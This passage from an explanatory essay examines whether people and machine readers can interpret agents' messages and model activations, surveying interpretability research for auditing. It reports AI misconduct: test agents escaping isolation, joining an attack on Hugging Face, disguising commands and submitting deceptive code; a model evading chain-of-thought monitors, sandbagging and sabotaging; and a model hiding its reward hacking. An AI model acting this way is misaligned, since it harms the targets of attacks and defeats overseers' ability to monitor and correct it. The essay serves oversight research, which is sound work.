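Commercial agents mostly can't use these methods. Ramesh and Li point out that their method requires access to a model's internal vectors, which companies selling models through an online interface don't usually provide. Most of the experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

Current protocols are designed for text. Fu and colleagues classify both the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol as text-level interfaces. Messages in the Model Context Protocol, for example, are in JSON, a structured text format that a person can open in any editor. But the courier agents could put their old strings of numbers in a text field, and the protocol would still deliver them.

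Text also lets developers build agents without planning for every partner. If each pair of models needs a converter in each direction, ten models need 90 converters, and updating one model could make 18 of them unreliable. Fu and colleagues list the effort of connecting many models as an open problem. With text, a new agent can join without further training.

People can also store written messages, search them after an accident and correct them in transit. A dispatcher who sees "send the frozen parcels to dock 2" and knows that dock 2 has flooded can change the number. Cheng and colleagues note that a cache leaves no transcript that people can read directly. A dispatcher also couldn't edit a cache by hand.

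A written message may still be unfaithful, like any readable explanation. A log shows what the warehouse agent told the van agent, but that may not be why the warehouse agent chose dock 2.

How much time agents spend on text therefore depends mainly on how much they have to write and read. At the speed that Fu and colleagues measured, a 15-token instruction about a van takes about a quarter of a second to write, which is too short a delay to matter to a courier firm. Agents need much more time if they pass long chains of reasoning back and forth, or if each has to read the same 32,000-token contract. But people can still read the contract even if the agents share a cache of it, so agents could exchange such background material as vectors and still write down what they decide. *HyLaT* (2026) explores this kind of mixture, with text and vectors in the same exchange. It also trains a text-only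 version on the same data, which is the comparison that Cache-to-Cache lacked.

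## Whether machine readers can explain agents to people

The courier firm could let its agents keep their strings of numbers and install a third program to read them. The dispatcher would get a line of English for each string, such as "send the refrigerated van to dock 2, because the frozen parcels are there". If these lines are accurate, the agents can use any code, and a person can still find out what they are doing and why.

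But the reader might misread a string. It might also give a plausible reason that played no part in what the warehouse agent computed. For example, it might cite frozen parcels because they are the usual reason for such trips. The dispatcher can't read the strings, so may have no way to tell whether the account is correct.

In 2017, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein made an early attempt at such a program in *Translating Neuralese*. They had no examples of messages paired with translations, so they matched an agent's message with an English phrase if both would lead a listener to the same belief about the world. Such a translation could show the dispatcher what the van agent will conclude from a string, but not why the warehouse agent sent it, which depends on what happened inside that agent.

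### Asking about a model's internals

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had a language model label individual neurons in GPT-2, an older model. In this kind of labelling, the model reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes down what they have in common, and researchers then score the label by how well it predicts the neuron's activity on other text (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The OpenAI researchers warned that a label can score well by capturing something that only correlates with what the neuron does.

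Newer readers take in activations, the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. Pan and co-authors introduced LatentQA, a method for training such readers, in 2024. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, researchers prompt the target model to take on a trait, such as a persona, and record its activations. Another language model writes questions and answers about the trait, and the reader learns to answer the questions from the activations.

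Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded this training to about a million examples. They added yes/no questions about many kinds of text, and an exercise in which the reader receives the activations of some words and predicts the words just before or after them. They tested their readers on secrets that did not appear in the text. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for inspecting a model's internals. In another, models followed a hidden instruction, which the reader identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

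The readers did worse on facts a model had learned in training about invented people. When the prompt contained only a person's name, they found the right answer, such as the person's favourite food or sport, about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

Despite these improvements, someone who relied on the reader in the Taboo test would get a wrong word about four times in five. The wrong answers would come without a warning, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train the reader to express uncertainty.

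### Whose knowledge the reader reports

Suppose the target model has processed the words "United States", and the reader correctly names the dollar as the country's currency. The reader may have found the dollar in the target's activations, or it may have found only the country and supplied the currency from its own training. In the second case, the answer is not evidence that the target's activations represent the currency.

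*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a LatentQA reader with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text and no activations. On six sets of questions like the one about the dollar, both averaged 64% with Llama 3.1-8B. With Ministral-8B, the copy that had only the text did better, at 68% against 61%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a reader got any information from the target's internals. When the researchers gave the reader knowledge that the target lacked, the reader often answered from its own knowledge.

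*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same difficulty with later machine readers. A reader can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, and its score will look like that of a reader that interprets the activation itself.

Readers are also less accurate on models unlike themselves. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with nearly 80% for a Llama reader. If this holds more widely, the best reader for the warehouse agent will be a copy of its own model. That is convenient for the engineers, but an auditor would prefer a reader without the agent's blind spots.

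### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder is a reader that learns without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target model. The first copy describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the first copy when the second gets close. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

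FVE = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activation gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The Anthropic researchers trained readers for three Claude models and reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers used these readers to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The reader's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. The reader's descriptions were useful here because people could check them against the training data.

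But the descriptions also contained many false statements about the text, and further training did not reduce them. A description might correctly mention Korean historical records but name a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, which suits an investigator looking for a lead. But a dispatcher who learns that a string has something to do with cold goods also needs the dock number.

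Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation is the wrong test of an explanation. A description may identify an activation without explaining what it does. Chalnev built a similar reader whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

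Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative and measuring

grounding of a claim = score with the original claim − score with the altered claim

Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by a publicly released reader for Qwen-2.5-7B made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, since a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Correcting for that would raise the figure to perhaps 7% or 8%. Dingeto found that most of the specific facts were missing from the activation, so the reader was presumably adding details to a correct general theme.

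Dingeto also ran experiments on artificial texts, where the true content of every activation was known. The two copies developed private codes that looked like English, in which the first copy made false statements that the second relied on to rebuild the activation. When a separately trained model did the rebuilding, the share of these false statements that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

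Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in their own readers' descriptions. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, which would be surprising if the wording carried such a code. They still expect enough training to produce one eventually.

A better test is to edit the description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the reader's description to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that experiments like this can show that an internal state affects the output. They doubt that the experiments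 show whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else, because each could respond to the edit in the same way.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the reader. During training, small additional predictors push the target to keep chosen content easy to read from its activations. Dingeto tried this on a model with 160 million parameters, then fitted a separate statistical probe to check claims about that content. The probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But someone has to choose the content in advance, so the method is least useful for concerns nobody thought to list, which were the main reason for wanting a person to check.

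### Tests closer to an auditor's work

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, when a book was written, and the native language of an English essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions can't have helped only by letting Qwen reconstruct the text, because it did worse when it had the whole text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. A firm with access to a stronger model might therefore learn more by having it read what the agents wrote than by translating their activations.

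Another of their tests is closer to what the dispatcher wants to know. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a second model had to judge from the reader's description whether the mark had caused the mistake. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also asked Qwen the question without the mark.

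Scores on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving. Giving the reader information from more layers and from earlier in the text did not help. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better reader wouldn't solve the problem, and the dispatcher would learn more about why the van went to dock 2 by running the agents again without the frozen parcels.

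Some of the scores fell with longer training while the reader got better at reconstruction, which supports Šekrst and Geld's objection. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones. But when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they used it only in a short final stage.

### Models as judges

Most of these experiments also used a language model to interpret the descriptions or judge whether they were correct. People have checked a few of these judgments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to identify which descriptions showed that Claude suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

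This is good evidence that the model can sort descriptions as the researchers would, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since the researchers and the model read the same words and could accept the same mistake. No one can directly observe whether Claude suspects a test, so the researchers made prompts more realistic, among other changes, and found that signs of suspicion tended to appear less often in the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reader might be responding to how artificial the prompts look, which greater realism would also reduce.

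The researchers also set up an almost entirely automated audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports. With descriptions from the reader, the agent could find the root cause of the target's behavior without seeing its training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. Two researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with them on 22 reports, but they don't mention checking it on new ones.

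In Dhurandhar and colleagues' framework, Sonnet was the target model whose performance improved. The experiment supports the claim that the reader makes Haiku more interpretable to another Claude model. It doesn't show whether a human auditor would find as much with the same descriptions, and the scores in Singh and colleagues' tests left the same question open. Hong and Roth give some reason for optimism, since they found that a model's explanations helped both people and language models predict its answers. But predicting answers was a simple task, and an auditor has to decide which of many descriptions to believe.

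### A model that teaches its user

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that the model should talk with its user, learn what the user knows, and use that knowledge to help the user understand the model. At the courier firm, the model might notice that the dispatcher knows the yard well but not how frozen goods have to travel, and start by explaining that.

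The proposal trades some completeness for interaction. It also depends on a cooperative model, and the paper describes it as less suitable for high-stakes situations where a model might be deceptive. A model that can explain its plan to a dispatcher could use the same skill to reassure the dispatcher about a bad plan.

Testing such a system is difficult because the user's replies help determine the model's next response, an effect the paper calls "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two dispatchers could get different explanations of the same plan, and one might do better because of the questions they asked. The approach seems most promising for learning from a model, such as learning concepts people don't have yet, and least promising for detecting deception by a model.

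### Reading the messages of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to exchange messages, although the tests were supposed to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how outside researchers tried to work out what the agents had been doing.

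Three investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need roughly 30 years to read the transcripts.

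The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often directed further agents of their own. The investigators then read selected passages and tried to check the findings. This was hard even though the agents under study had written in words. One request to another agent, for example, ran names, abbreviations and technical references into a single long string of capitals. Messages and fragments of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. The reading agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow.

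Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One machine reader missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors made the agents look better than they were. One agent had submitted a malicious change to private code with a harmless-sounding description. The reader's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second reader review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

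The investigators also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and METR worried that reading about agents working together against their instructions might encourage the machine readers to do the same. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The records were also incomplete, because agents had exchanged some messages elsewhere, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else. All the disguises METR found were small and obvious, but it might have missed more skilful ones.

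The investigators could still check some results without relying on the readers' judgment. For example, they reconstructed when each action took place and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. They had no correct answers to check against for why an agent joined the attack, so METR's findings about timing and the number of messages are probably more reliable than its accounts of motives. METR believes a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, but nobody had that much time.

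### Reasoning that gives less away

METR's investigators could draw on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This evidence may become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

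When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the company thinks such evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

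OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Tools that read activations are an obvious candidate, since a model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning more easily than out of the computation that produces the plan. But they take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Claude for signs that it suspected a test, they sampled 50 tokens from each response. In a scenario about blackmail, the samples missed suspicions that Claude had stated openly elsewhere in the same response. Neither method can replace the other, so a sensible auditor would read both the chain of thought and the activations.

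### Understanding through a reader, or trusting it

This work is encouraging for supporters of the human-tied definition, because the roundtable's definition requires only that someone *can* put a system's workings into words that people understand. If a machine reader does this accurately, the courier firm's code meets the requirement even though nobody at the firm can read it. On this view, agents can use whatever language suits them, and people can still understand what they do.

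On the opposing view, the dispatcher has only exchanged trust in the warehouse agent for trust in the machine reader. The dispatcher still can't tell whether a string means dock 2, and now has to wonder whether two programs are reliable instead of one.

The exchange may still be worthwhile, because engineers can test a reader on cases where they know the answer, as Karvonen and colleagues did with secret words. A reader that passes many such tests deserves more trust than an agent's own account of itself. But the dispatcher needs the tests to use cases like the firm's own, because a reader that can find a secret word may fail to find the reason for a delivery. A second reader helps if it makes different mistakes, which is less likely if both are copies of the same model.

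Capable models may well learn to interpret one another's messages, whether in words or in vectors, but a firm would be unwise to rely on this for safety. It could instead require people to understand what the agents propose to do, and care less about how the agents arrived at the proposal. A delivery schedule names vans, docks and times, so a person can read it whatever language the agents used to plan it. The dispatcher could reject any schedule that came without a clear explanation, and might notice that three vans were due outside the primary school at three in the afternoon. This works only if the agents have to wait for approval. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not submit a plan to anyone at OpenAI, and investigators had to reconstruct it from what the agents left behind.
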